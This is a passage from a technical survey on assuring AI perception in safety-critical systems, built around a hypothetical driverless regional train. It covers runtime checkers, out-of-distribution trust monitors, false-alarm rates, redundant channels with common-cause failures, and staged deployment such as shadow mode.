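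The main weakness is that the distance comes from the vision network, and the second computer gives little protection against the network's errors if it runs the same one. Huang and colleagues report how fast the system reacts but not how often it misses a person, so their results support their timing claim much better than their safety claim. They claim only a practical route towards full certification. By Bansal and colleagues' criterion, this design is closer to an AI that carries out the safety function than to one limited by a checker.

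### The cost of needless interventions

A checker that stops the machine too often may be safe but useless. In simulations by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was made to miss an obstacle in the car's own lane. The car crashed in all ten runs without a checker and in none with one. But when the obstacle was in the next lane and posed no danger, the cautious checker let the car finish its route in only 10% of runs. When the checker had lane data, it could release the accelerator instead of braking hard, and the car finished in 70% of runs. Without a checker, the car finished every time, in about 10.5 seconds instead of 15.

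Telling the AI why the checker rejected its plan can also help. In a test with a different planner, the checker sent the obstacle's position to the planner so it could try again. The car completed 29 of 39 runs, whereas in the earlier test with an obstacle in its lane it always came to a standstill. The planner must be able to accept such constraints and react before the car reaches the braking zone. The checker still tests the new plan, so the guarantee does not depend on the AI using the information well.

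Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes the same trade-off for a robot arm that shares its workspace with a person. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each protective measure made the arm safer, and the combination was safer than any single measure. But the measures also kept the arm from finishing some tasks that the AI would have completed safely without them. The institute calls the lost productivity acceptable but gives no rates, so outside readers cannot judge whether it is.

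The AI is restricted partly because the recoverable region is smaller than it needs to be. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) give mobile robots several trusted controllers. The monitor can choose between them according to the situation, which gives the AI more room to act. The robots stayed safe under injected faults, but the additional controllers mean there is more trusted software to verify.

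Designers will always feel pressure to loosen the limits. The rover's side zones were deliberately small, because the corridor was only about two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. On the train, a clear distance of 400 m means a limit of 83 km/h, so a 60 km journey would take 43 minutes instead of the 30 minutes it would take at 120 km/h. A railway might be tempted to assume better brakes or a longer view, which would allow higher speeds but weaken the condition that the guarantee depends on.

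### Tasks without a simple checker

Sorting suits this approach unusually well, because checking that a list is sorted is far easier than sorting it. Checking perception is no easier than perceiving, since a program can only check that the track is clear by looking at it again. Fenn and colleagues report a related objection from a team that includes Rushby, that the main system will always have better perception than its monitor. The monitor would then overrule the better-informed AI, often wrongly.

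A simpler sensor can still help if it has a narrower task. Lidar, for example, can detect that something solid is in the way without recognising it as a person. But the range at which detection is guaranteed limits the train's speed. If lidar were guaranteed to detect a person at 100 m, the formula would allow the train only 40 km/h, which might be acceptable in a depot but not on a main line.

Another approach is to make the AI supply evidence that is easier to check than the scene itself. Chow, Richmond and colleagues propose this architecture for cars in *Certified Control*. A small monitor, the sensors and the basic controls form the trusted base. The main controller submits each action with evidence that it is safe, and the monitor checks the evidence. The AI does the hard work of finding the relevant measurements. The approach is promising for showing where the road surface is visible,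 but less so for an obstacle that the sensors barely register.

Even when a conventional program can do the whole task, AI may do it with less memory and power. Fenn and colleagues discuss a collision avoidance system for drones in which neural networks save both by replacing large lookup tables, except in situations where the networks perform badly. The networks must still meet the full integrity requirements, because nothing checks them in the situations they handle alone.

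For the example train, the most practical form of bounded operation may be to let the network request a lower speed than the signalling allows, but never a higher one. The checker then needs no proof that the track is clear, because it never relies on the network to permit anything. A false alarm delays the train. If the network misses a person, the train is no less safe than it was without the network, but only while the driver keeps watching and the railway does not raise its speed limits because the network is there.

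## Detecting when an AI output should not be trusted

The example train's speed check can detect that the train is going too fast, but not that the network has missed a person. For that, the train needs a trust monitor, a runtime monitor that estimates whether the network's output for the current image is likely to be right. The monitor has no correct answer to compare the output with, so it relies on indirect signs of trouble in the image, in the network's internal values or in a series of outputs.

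### Why an output can be wrong

SAFEXPLAIN distinguishes three cases on CORDIS: unfamiliar input, a model that is unreliable on familiar input, and too little information. These cases call for different remedies.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign reader built for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside its operational design domain. A rare European sign lies inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few photographs of it. Both signs are unlike the training data. The network might also fail to learn a third sign that is well represented in the training data, because the developers chose the training settings with the best overall score. Comparing an image of that sign with the training data won't reveal the problem.

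A sensor limits how much information an image contains. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, shows a 12-megapixel photograph in which a helicopter covers a single pixel. The train's camera has a similar problem. A person 1.7 m tall standing 794 m away spans an angle of about 0.12°, which is about four pixels if the camera has 1,080 rows of pixels covering 30°. More training cannot restore the missing detail, but a longer lens could capture it. Brightening a dark image doesn't help much and may hide the problem, because the brightened image passes a brightness check but still contains less information than a daylight image.

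Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the research field that deals with unfamiliar inputs, but papers often use the name for methods that look for any kind of error. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter division. One monitor checks the operating conditions, another compares the input with the training data, and an "out-of-model-scope" monitor looks for signs that the particular network in use is failing.

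### What the monitors compute

The simplest monitors apply rules to the operating conditions and the image quality. Dario and colleagues test their monitor on a network that locates the runway during a landing. The monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted approach, then measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied its pixel values are) and amount of edges. If any of these properties is more extreme than in almost all the training images, the monitor rejects the image. Engineers can verify such rules as they would other software. But the rules miss many unfamiliar inputs, such as a person in an unusual posture, who barely changes the brightness of an image.

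Distance scores use the network's features, the list of numbers **z** that it computes from an image before producing its answer. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance *d*:

d² = (**z** − **μ**)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**z** − **μ**).

Here **μ** is the average of the features over the training images and Σ is their covariance, which describes how they vary together. If a single feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 gives a distance of 3. Other methods measure the distance to the nearest training images, or estimate the density of training data around the new image. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, can also be used as a test because it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly.

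All these scores measure how unfamiliar an input is, which is different from whether the output is wrong. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether three of them could predict when an object detector would miss a person in ordinary photographs. It used AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 50%, and the three methods scored between 52% and 54%.

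The researchers then labelled each training image by whether the detector had missed someone, and used these labels to train a monitor that compares the detector's features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. This raised the AUROC to 93%. The method requires a large set of labelled failures, and the train's computer would have to run a second large network alongside the detector.

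Uncertainty estimates usually start from the scores the network attaches to its answers. These scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning they match how often the answers are correct. Cima and colleagues cite evidence that modern networks are often badly calibrated, though developers can rescale the scores afterwards. A monitor can also run the network on several altered copies of an image and measure how much the answers differ. SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released a software library that does this, along with autoencoders that check inputs, outputs and internal values. But the copies can all lead to the same wrong answer. An object detector also attaches scores to the objects it reports, so a person it misses may have no score.

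Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a range around each new prediction that contains the true value at a stated rate, such as 95%. The basic method assumes that new data resemble the data used to set the range. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two ways to relax this assumption. A robust version allows the data to shift up to a fixed size, while an adaptive version allows any shift but has a slightly weaker guarantee. Even if the range contains the true value 95% of the time overall, it could miss it most of the time in a particular period, such as one foggy night.

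Consistency checks compare successive outputs and flag detections that suddenly disappear or jump. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, propose looking for outputs that are out of bounds now, have oscillated recently or are heading out of bounds. A second camera allows a similar comparison. For one detector in *Failing to Learn* (2017), checks over time flagged 13,205 suspected errors and checks between two cameras flagged 8,572, but only 2,637 were flagged by both, so using both checks widens coverage.

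A detector's output can be consistent from image to image even when it keeps missing an object. In an example from *RailVQA* (2026), a bicycle lay on the track and the detector reported "No objects" for 20 images in a row. A large multimodal model found the bicycle after the system prompted it to ignore the detector and look at the images.

### Measured results

A monitor has two error rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of good cases it rejects, and the miss rate is the share of bad cases it accepts. Papers on OOD detection often treat familiar images as "positive", so the "false positive rate" in their tables is what a safety engineer would call the miss rate.

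*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek et al., 2026) compares 21 scoring methods on 15 sets of unfamiliar photographs. The classifiers had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. The new test set contains 655 images that were mislabelled in ImageNet, such as a small striped fish labelled as an electric ray. The table lists these results alongside tests of other monitors, but the rates are not directly comparable because the studies count different things.

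| Test | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rozumnyi and colleagues: plants, the easiest set | 5% of familiar images | 1.2% of unfamiliar images |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues: the hardest older set | 5% of familiar images | 48% of unfamiliar images |
| Rozumnyi and colleagues: wrongly labelled images, best usable method | 5% of familiar images | 51% of unfamiliar images |
| Zimmermann and colleagues: people in COCO photographs | 5% of images in which the detector missed nobody | 15.5% of the people in accepted images, compared with 35.7% without a monitor |
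| Dario and colleagues: 2,212 synthetic runway images, three monitors together | 39% of correct outputs | 52% of wrong outputs |
| Kaakai and Raffi: 11,000 photographs of welds, rules for blur and brightness | 21–32% of alarms | 0–10% of degraded images |

The wrongly labelled images were bound to be hard, since they had already fooled human labellers. When Rozumnyi and colleagues gave the best method the names of the unfamiliar objects in advance, its miss rate fell to 6%. The networks could tell the objects apart, but the monitor needed their names, and no railway can list everything that might end up on a track.

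The 5% threshold also hides how a monitor behaves in new conditions. Zimmermann and colleagues applied theirs unchanged to drawings, paintings, bad weather and other unusual images. On average, the detector found 34.2% of the people in images the monitor accepted, compared with 29.1% without the monitor. In bad weather, the condition that matters most for a train, detection rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Yet the paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for both familiar and new kinds of image.

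In the runway test, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images, under a strict standard that counted imprecise locations as errors. The three monitors caught about half of these errors but rejected correct outputs on 31% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider this loss of availability too high for safety-critical use. Their monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones might be good enough.

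The weld monitor looks much better because it was tested on an easier task. An independent French laboratory tested whether it detected blur and bad lighting, not whether it detected the AI's errors in assessing the weld.

### False alarms on the train

At the train's 10 images a second, a monitor with the 5% false-alarm rate common in research would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. Suppose a much better one raises only one per 100,000 images, and the train stops at every alarm. Then

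36,000 images per hour ÷ 100,000 images per false alarm = 0.36 false alarms per hour,

which adds up to 3,600 false stops in 10,000 hours. If the network misses one real obstacle in that time and the monitor catches the error, one stop in 3,601 is justified. Limiting false stops to one per 1,000 hours would require a rate of one per 36 million images.

*Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes simulations of an AI-controlled train whose network often detected stop signals that weren't there. Without further checks on the network's output, the train was safe in every run but made no progress, because it stopped before the first false signal.

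The example train can wait for three doubtful images in a row before it reacts. How much this reduces false stops depends on *c*, the chance that a false alarm continues into the next image. If 3,600 false alarms begin in 10,000 hours, the number that reach three images is

3,600 × c².

If errors in successive images are independent, *c* equals the ordinary rate of one in 100,000, and almost no false stops remain. With *c* = 0.5, 900 remain, and with *c* = 0.9, 2,916 remain.

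Both kinds of error occur in practice. *The missing link* (2021) gives the example of a system that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. Rain can cause errors that are independent from one image to the next, while the car's reflective surface causes errors that continue as long as the surface is in view. Cima and colleagues also expect longer runs of errors where the network had little training data.

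Waiting also delays the response when the alarm is real. If the monitor recognises a real problem in 80% of images, independently each time, it needs 4.8 images on average to get three alarms in a row. The train travels about 16 m in that time, which is acceptable at a range of 800 m. Long gaps in detection are more serious. In driving experiments described in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps affected collisions much more than the detection rate did.

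### What an alarm should trigger

When the AI only informs the driver, the monitor has to warn the driver when the display is unreliable. A false alarm every three hours might be tolerable, because it does not stop the train. In bounded operation, the monitor triggers the fallback to conventional speed limits.

In autonomous operation, the monitor may have to choose between channels, such as a camera and a lidar, and a wrong choice can discard the only correct detection. A cautious design would brake if either channel reports an obstacle, and use the trust scores only to decide whether to accept a report that the track is clear.

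Cima and colleagues rate how serious a failure is for a camera system that detects other aircraft:

| Failure of the detection system | With a pilot | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, no aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| Reported, aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| Not reported, no aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Not reported, aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

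With a pilot, reporting the failure reduces the worst rating from hazardous to minor, because the pilot can look out of the window. This assumes the pilot has stayed alert despite having the system. Without a pilot, the worst rating falls only from catastrophic to hazardous, because a warning does not restore the ability to detect the other aircraft.

The required error rates therefore differ between levels. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a numerical false-alarm rate at a given detection rate, instead of asking for a "robust" detector.

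### Assurance for the monitor itself

Many of these monitors are neural networks or rely on one, so they need their own evidence, as Fenn and colleagues pointed out for aviation. *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (2019) calls this a "catch-22" and asks whether supervising one deep-learning component with another gains anything. It also notes the usual reply that safety engineers often use two independently built components for the same task.

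A monitor can reliably catch a network's errors only if the two don't fail for the same reasons. When Dario and colleagues added strong noise to runway images, the network's error rate rose to 82%. A monitor that checked brightness and similar properties rejected every image, but one that used the network's own features caught only about 6% of the errors, probably because the noise distorted those features too. Kaakai and Raffi make avoiding such shared failures a design principle. A separate monitor with its own input is a better start than one built into the network, though it takes more computing time.

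Another option is to keep the monitor simple enough for conventional assurance. But a monitor simpler than the main channel can detect only some of that channel's errors, as *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) acknowledges. The monitor in that paper mainly checks for wrong positions and speeds, while a check that uses a redundant sensor covers missed objects.

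Cima and colleagues take a stricter view. They would assign a high assurance level to the network, the object-tracking software and the OOD monitor as a group, and would not let developers lower it by adding an outer safety monitor. They argue that if a monitor has to be very complex, putting that complexity into the main function instead may make the system more reliable. This makes most sense in autonomous operation, where detecting an error is of limited use if nothing else can do the task.

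A learned monitor can still be worth having if the safety case claims no more than tests support. In the runway test, the monitors roughly halved the share of images with an undetected error, from 20.2% to 10.5%. If a better network made a dangerous error once in 10,000 images, a monitor that halved that rate would still leave 1.8 undetected errors per hour at the train's frame rate.

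## Autonomous operation, where the AI carries out the safety function

If the example train has no driver and its neural network misses a person on the track, the train won't brake unless another channel detects the person. The speed check from bounded operation does not help if it gets the clear distance from the same network.

In autonomous operation, the network is part of the safety function and must meet that function's integrity level. For cars, *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists tolerated failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ for ASIL C and 10⁻⁸ for ASIL D, both per hour. Railways are further from using AI this way. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, 2022) points out that current railway standards forbid AI components above SIL 1, while train protection needs SIL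 4.

Removing the driver also removes some abilities that nobody had listed as safety functions. Haxthausen and colleagues mention drivers who hear a rail break, or who notice from the movement of the dampers that the train took a set of points too fast. Drivers also adapt quickly. If someone shines a lamp at a switched-off signal to make it look lit, a railway can warn its drivers almost at once, but a neural network may need new training data, tests and approval. A remote control link would let a person take over, provided the train can detect that something is wrong.

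### Trains that can stop and aircraft that cannot

A train can reach a safe state by stopping. If its detector fails, it can stop within the stretch of track the detector has just checked, as long as the detector's range exceeds the stopping distance. Two channels are then enough, because the train can stop whenever they disagree. However, stopping in a smoke-filled tunnel may put passengers in more danger than moving slowly through it.

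An aircraft has to keep flying, so its essential functions must be fail-operational. If two channels disagree, there is no way to determine which one is wrong, but a third channel allows a majority vote.

The time needed to reach a safe state largely determines how much redundancy a system needs. Suppose each of two channels breaks down once in 10,000 hours, independently, and the system detects every breakdown. One of them fails at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the other must then work until the machine is safe. For a car that can pull over in 30 seconds, the rate of losing both channels is

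2 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 30/3,600 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

For an aircraft two hours from an airport, it is

2 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 2 = 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

The car meets a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the aircraft misses it by a factor of 40 and needs another channel.

The final manoeuvre is also a safety function. A car that pulls over needs steering, brakes, power and enough perception to find a free space at the roadside, and it can't rely on the channel that has just failed. A train can continue more slowly using its remaining perception, for example at 40 km/h with a lidar that reliably detects people at 100 m.

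### Copies and votes

Redundancy began as a defence against hardware faults, and neural networks need that defence as much as other software does. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022) found that one flipped bit can make an object detector lose up to about 90% of its correct detections in an image, or report more than 100 objects that are not there. If a bit is permanently stuck at 1, these false objects can persist through a whole sequence of images, so a monitor that waits for several images to agree would not filter them out.

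Small microcontrollers reach ASIL D by running the same program on two cores in lockstep and comparing the results. *Software-only Diverse Redundancy on GPUs for Autonomous Driving Platforms* (Alcaide, Kosmidis and colleagues) reports that doing this with graphics processors takes two of them, which doubles the hardware cost. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) proposes a cheaper method that stores three copies of only the most critical parameters and uses the value on which at least two agree. If those were 10% of all parameters, storage would grow by 20%. The method repairs damaged parameters but doesn't correct later calculation errors or mistakes the network learned in training.

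Where the copies run also matters. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki treat all the processor cores on one card as a single unit that can fail together, because the cores share power and a clock. Using different types of core can protect against systematic faults in a processor or its software tools, but the remedy for a design fault that reappears in every version of the application is to develop each version separately.

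Identical copies should give identical answers, so any difference indicates a fault. Different networks can disagree even when the hardware works, and a vote between two of them can therefore end in a third result, which *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) calls "undecided". The system needs a rule for such cases. Suppose three independent channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and raise a false alarm on one clear stretch of track in 1,000. The rule for reporting an obstacle then has a large effect:

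| Channels that must detect the obstacle | Missed obstacles | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 in a billion | About 3 in 1,000 |
| At least two | About 3 in a million | About 3 in a million |
| All three | About 3 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |

Majority voting can be a good compromise when the channels are equally capable. But if two cameras miss a fallen tree in the dark and a lidar detects it, the majority is wrong. A train would be safer if it braked for any single detection, but it would also have more false alarms, as the table shows.

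### Misses with a common cause

The figures in the table assume that the channels err independently. If two channels each miss one obstacle in 1,000, independence means that they jointly miss one in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses come from causes that defeat both, such as a person hidden by a signal post. Safety engineers usually write this share as β. With *p* as the miss rate of one channel, the joint miss rate is

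βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵.

The joint failure rate is therefore about 5 in 100,000, some 50 times higher than one in a million. Nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Adding a third channel that fails from the same causes would barely help, and halving *p* would only halve the joint rate, rather than cut it to a quarter as it would with independent channels.

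The difference can determine whether a design is acceptable. If the train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, the independent pair misses obstacles at a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well below the limit of 10⁻⁹. With 5% shared misses, the rate is 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is too high.

Two channels can also fail together without a shared fault, because some conditions are hard for both. Suppose 10% of obstacles are in fog, and each channel misses one in 100 of those and none of the others. Each channel then misses one in 1,000 obstacles overall. Even if the channels err independently within the fog, both miss one in 10,000 of the obstacles there, or one in 100,000 overall. That is ten times the rate of one in 1,000,000 expected if their failures were fully independent.

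Designers try to reduce these overlaps by making the channels different, but each kind of difference removes only some of the common causes. Two networks with different structures may fail on different inputs, but if they were trained on the same images, they may have learned the same labelling mistakes. Collecting separate training data would help with that, although both networks would still depend on camera images. A lidar or radar works in the dark and in low sun, when a camera may be blind. However, all the sensors on the front of a train share its position, so none of them can see around a bend. The channels may also share a specification that omits a case such as people lying down.

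### How often different networks make the same errors

*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) measured how often object detectors are wrong in the same cases, using 2,000 images from each of five cameras on a car in a driving simulator. A case counted as an error if a detector missed an object or reported one that was not there. One detector, YOLOv8n, was wrong in 19.4% of cases. Two different detectors were both wrong in 9.6%, and five were all wrong in 4.4%. No voting rule can correct an error that every detector makes, so 4.4% is the lowest error rate any vote among the five could reach.

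Changing the viewpoint helped less than changing the network. In 9.7% of cases, YOLOv8n gave a wrong result for all five camera views. The cameras were at most 1.2 m apart, so their images showed much the same scene.

The published figures also allow a comparison with independence. For YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, a detector with a different structure, at least one was wrong in 27.45% of cases and both were wrong in 9.59%, so their separate error rates add up to 37.04%. Two independent detectors with that total would both be wrong in at most 0.1852² = 3.4% of cases. The same calculation for two other pairs gives:

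| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Highest value if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv5n, from one family | 15.6% | 4.1% | 3.8 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% | 2.8 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 1.8 |

FCOS and SSD shared the fewest errors of all 21 pairs, but each shared more than a third of its errors with the other, on average. For YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, the share was about half. These detectors are wrong far more often than one in 1,000, and many of their errors may involve objects too small or distant to matter, so the shares may not apply to a railway. Still, they suggest that 5% is optimistic for two networks that use the same camera. If two channels that each miss one obstacle in 1,000 shared half their misses, the pair would miss about one in 2,000, hardly better than a single channel.

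Voting also brought smaller gains than one might expect from the overlap figures. Nagao and Machida scored the combined output by mean average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false detections. The best single detector scored 0.588, and four detectors scored 0.609 when at least half had to agree on an object. When all five detectors had to agree, the score fell to 0.410, below the weakest detector's own score of 0.427.

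### Semantic diverse redundancy

Developing several networks is expensive. In *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), Martí Caro, Axel Brando and Jaume Abella of the Barcelona Supercomputing Center propose a way to get some diversity from a single network. They observe that conventional redundancy requires results to match bit for bit, which is stricter than a detector needs. If two copies of the network detect the same person, one with a score of 0.91 and the other with 0.88, both are right. Designers can therefore give each copy a slightly different image, as long as the correct answer stays the same.

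The software that accompanies the paper, *GPU Implementation of Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* (2024), works in four steps:

1. It makes two or three versions of the camera image. One may be the original, another a mirror image, and another the original shifted by a few pixels. Noise, blur and small rotations are other options.
2. It runs the detector YOLOv4 on each version.
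3. It reverses any mirroring or shifting, so that the detected objects line up again.
4. It merges the results by voting, by averaging the scores or by taking the highest score.

The merging rule matters here too. Suppose the original image gives a person a score of 0.3, the mirrored image 0.4 and the shifted image 0.7, and the system reports anything above 0.5. Taking the highest score detects the person, but taking the average, 0.47, or a majority vote misses the person. However, if a hardware fault makes one copy report a person who isn't there, taking the highest score lets the system report that false detection.

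The method is meant to tolerate both random hardware faults and the network's own inaccuracies. The researchers tested it on photographs of streets and everyday scenes from two public collections, KITTI and COCO, and injected faults by corrupting a random operation in a random layer of the network. The software can inject a fault into one copy or all copies at once, so the researchers can also test a common-cause hardware failure. Caro and colleagues published a journal version as *Semantic Diverse DMR and TMR for High-Integrity AI-Based Function Efficiency* (2025).

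Running three copies at full speed requires three parallel computing units. The published software instead runs them all on one graphics processor, which is slower. If the example train's network keeps the processor fully busy for 40 milliseconds per image, two copies take 80 milliseconds, which fits into the 100 milliseconds between images, but three copies take 120 milliseconds, which is too long.

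Altering the image probably works best for borderline detections, where a small change can push the score over the threshold. It is less likely to help when a person is in a posture the network never learned, because all the copies have the same parameters and training data. It cannot help if the camera did not capture the person.

### An ensemble that can decline to answer

In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), Aldomà, Brando, Abella and colleagues arranged three specialised classifiers in a row, each with a gatekeeper network that estimates whether its classifier will be right. If the estimate is above 0.9, the classifier answers. Otherwise the image moves to the next classifier, which the researchers trained on the images that earlier gatekeepers had rejected. If all three gatekeepers reject an image, the system gives no answer and leaves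 the decision to something outside it.

The test used 12,630 photographs of German traffic signs:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier alone | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| Three classifiers, with the option to decline | 64.1% | 7.9% | 28.0% |
| Three classifiers, always answering | 67.3% | 32.7% | 0% |

The large drop in wrong answers came mainly from the option to decline to answer. The first gatekeeper alone cut them to 5.6% but left 41.7% of the images unanswered. The second and third classifiers then answered about a third of those images, and 17% of those answers were wrong. The classifiers were very small networks with poor accuracy, and Aldomà and colleagues note that better ones could replace them.

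The required computation is not reported, but it can be estimated from the reported counts. An average image needs about 1.7 gatekeeper runs and 0.7 classifier runs. A real-time system has to reserve enough time for the worst case, which is three gatekeeper runs and one classifier run.

Declining to answer is useful if something else can respond safely. Aldomà and colleagues suggest that a car could slow down, or switch on its lights to see a sign better. A driverless train could slow down too, but it would rarely reach full speed if it did so for 28% of its images.

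### A design for driverless trains on open lines

Haxthausen and colleagues combined many of these elements in a design for trains with no staff on board, running on ordinary European lines. Their main decision was to use AI only for perception in the most critical functions. A conventional program, the kernel, makes every braking decision, and developers can certify it at SIL 4 under existing railway standards. The signalling system keeps trains apart, so the obstacle detector only has to detect obstacles such as people, animals, fallen trees and cars on level crossings.

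An obstacle on the track would set off the following steps:

1. Two channels, each with its own sensor, look for obstacles by different methods. One could use a neural network and the other conventional image processing, or one a camera and the other radar.
2. A voter compares their results. If both report an obstacle but at different distances, it passes on the shorter distance. If they contradict each other for too long, it reports a failure.
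3. The kernel calculates where the train would stop. If the obstacle is far away, it slows the train gently in case the obstacle moves. If the obstacle stays, the train stops, and if it is too close for normal braking, the kernel uses the emergency brake.
4. After a failure, the train continues at reduced performance, or a person takes over remotely or on board.

A pair of channels like this is fail-safe because it either gives a result that both channels support or reports a failure. To keep the train running despite failures, the design combines three or more pairs that use different technologies, and the kernel votes on their results.

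The safety argument depends on the two channels in a pair being independent. Haxthausen and colleagues call channels independent if they reach their results for different reasons, for instance if one recognises a vehicle on the track by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. They argue that the probability of a joint error is then the product of the separate probabilities, and they propose to check independence with statistical tests and with methods that show which part of an image led to a result. But thick fog can hide both the wheels and the grille. Relying on different features makes joint errors less likely but does not make the channels' errors statistically independent, so the tests would have to cover difficult conditions separately.

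For the AI parts, they used ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products. They concluded that certification was feasible for freight trains, metros and trams, but that a trustworthy safety case for high-speed passenger trains was "infeasible today". The reason was the range of obstacle detection, for which they found experimental evidence only up to 120 km/h. They left out automatic monitoring of the vehicle's condition because it was unclear how to specify adequate performance.

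This was a thought experiment, and Haxthausen and colleagues acknowledge that a real certification would also need risk figures. Their conclusion does not cover the example train, which runs at exactly 120 km/h but is a regional passenger train, a type they do not list.

At 300 km/h and the same deceleration of 0.7 m/s², a high-speed train needs almost 5 km to stop. A person at that distance would be less than one pixel tall in the camera described earlier. Later work gives little reason to expect a quick solution. *RailGoerl24*, from 2025, still treats this detection task as the barrier to driverless operation, even for much slower main-line trains.

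If a detector only has to match the driver, as Tagiew and Balaji propose, the standard is low, because a driver at 300 km/h sees a person far too late. Braking from 240 m away would slow the train only to about 293 km/h before it reached the person. High-speed lines must therefore rely mostly on keeping people off the track, and a detector that only matched the driver would add very little protection. By that standard, obstacle detection may be a weaker objection to driverless high-speed trains than Haxthausen and colleagues suggest, and the driver's other duties may matter more.

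The more favourable conclusion for freight trains, metros and trams is now harder to defend in one respect. Haxthausen and colleagues allow a pair of channels to consist of two different networks that analyse the same scene, but the overlaps that Nagao and Machida measured suggest that such a pair would fall well short of independence. A camera paired with radar should be more independent, but Nagao and Machida tested only cameras, so their results cannot show by how much.

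## Moving a system up or down a level of autonomy

The owner of the example train would probably replace the driver with a detector in stages. The owner would normally run the detector for months on trains that people still drive, then give it limited authority on one line before using it elsewhere. Each step changes a system that already carries passengers, and some steps remove a protection that earlier evidence depended on.

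### Running the AI without authority

The least risky trial, which engineers often call shadow mode, is to install the detector on ordinary trains and connect its output only to a recorder. The driver never sees the output, so a mistake cannot mislead anyone, but the detector still meets real weather, dirt and vibration. Running it on the final hardware also exposes mismatches with the training set-up. Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI in Action*, describe a model that learns from high-definition simulated images and then fails with a real camera of lower resolution. They recommend treating readiness for deployment as a separate milestone from a successful prototype.

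Engineers then have to work out when the detector was right. The video is a better guide than the driver's braking, because drivers detect a person at only about 240 m. If a person standing still is plainly visible at 100 m, they were 800 m away 21 seconds earlier, so engineers can go back through the recording and mark the images in which the detector should already have reported someone. They can also count how often the detector would have stopped the train unnecessarily.

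Shadow mode suits a detector because its output has little effect on what the camera records next. It is less informative for an AI that chooses the speed. An AI that drove 5 km/h slower than the driver would be 83 m further back after a minute, and the recording cannot show what it would have done from there. Because shadow mode is silent, it also cannot test how drivers respond to warnings, so that requires a separate trial.

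### Limited release and wider conditions

When the detector is first given control of the brakes, the supervising driver should be able to catch its errors. A driver who sees a person at 240 m and needs two seconds to react can stop in time from at most about 61 km/h, according to the speed formula from bounded operation. The first release should therefore be limited to low speeds, daylight and one line.

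Rushby describes a similar progression for aircraft. A new type enters service with only a few planes, so flight tests need to justify confidence in perhaps the first six months of operation. If no problem appears, the record from those months supports confidence in the next six, when more planes are flying. Otherwise, the operator grounds the fleet and fixes the problem. The argument also needs strong prior evidence that the software has no faults, and this evidence normally comes from requirements and a visible design. A neural network has neither, so a clean record supports a smaller expansion than it would for conventional software.

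Waymo expanded its driverless taxi service in roughly this way. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that Waymo's cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, they drove 70,000 miles without a driver in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024.

Waymo's safety record in one city carried over only partly to another. Its crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but 35% below it in San Francisco. Human drivers crash less often per mile in San Francisco, which explains part of the difference, but Waymo's own rate was also about 40% higher there. A railway that moves its detector from a flat line to a mountain line, or from summer to winter, should likewise expect its earlier results to apply only partly, and should run the detector silently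 again before giving it authority.

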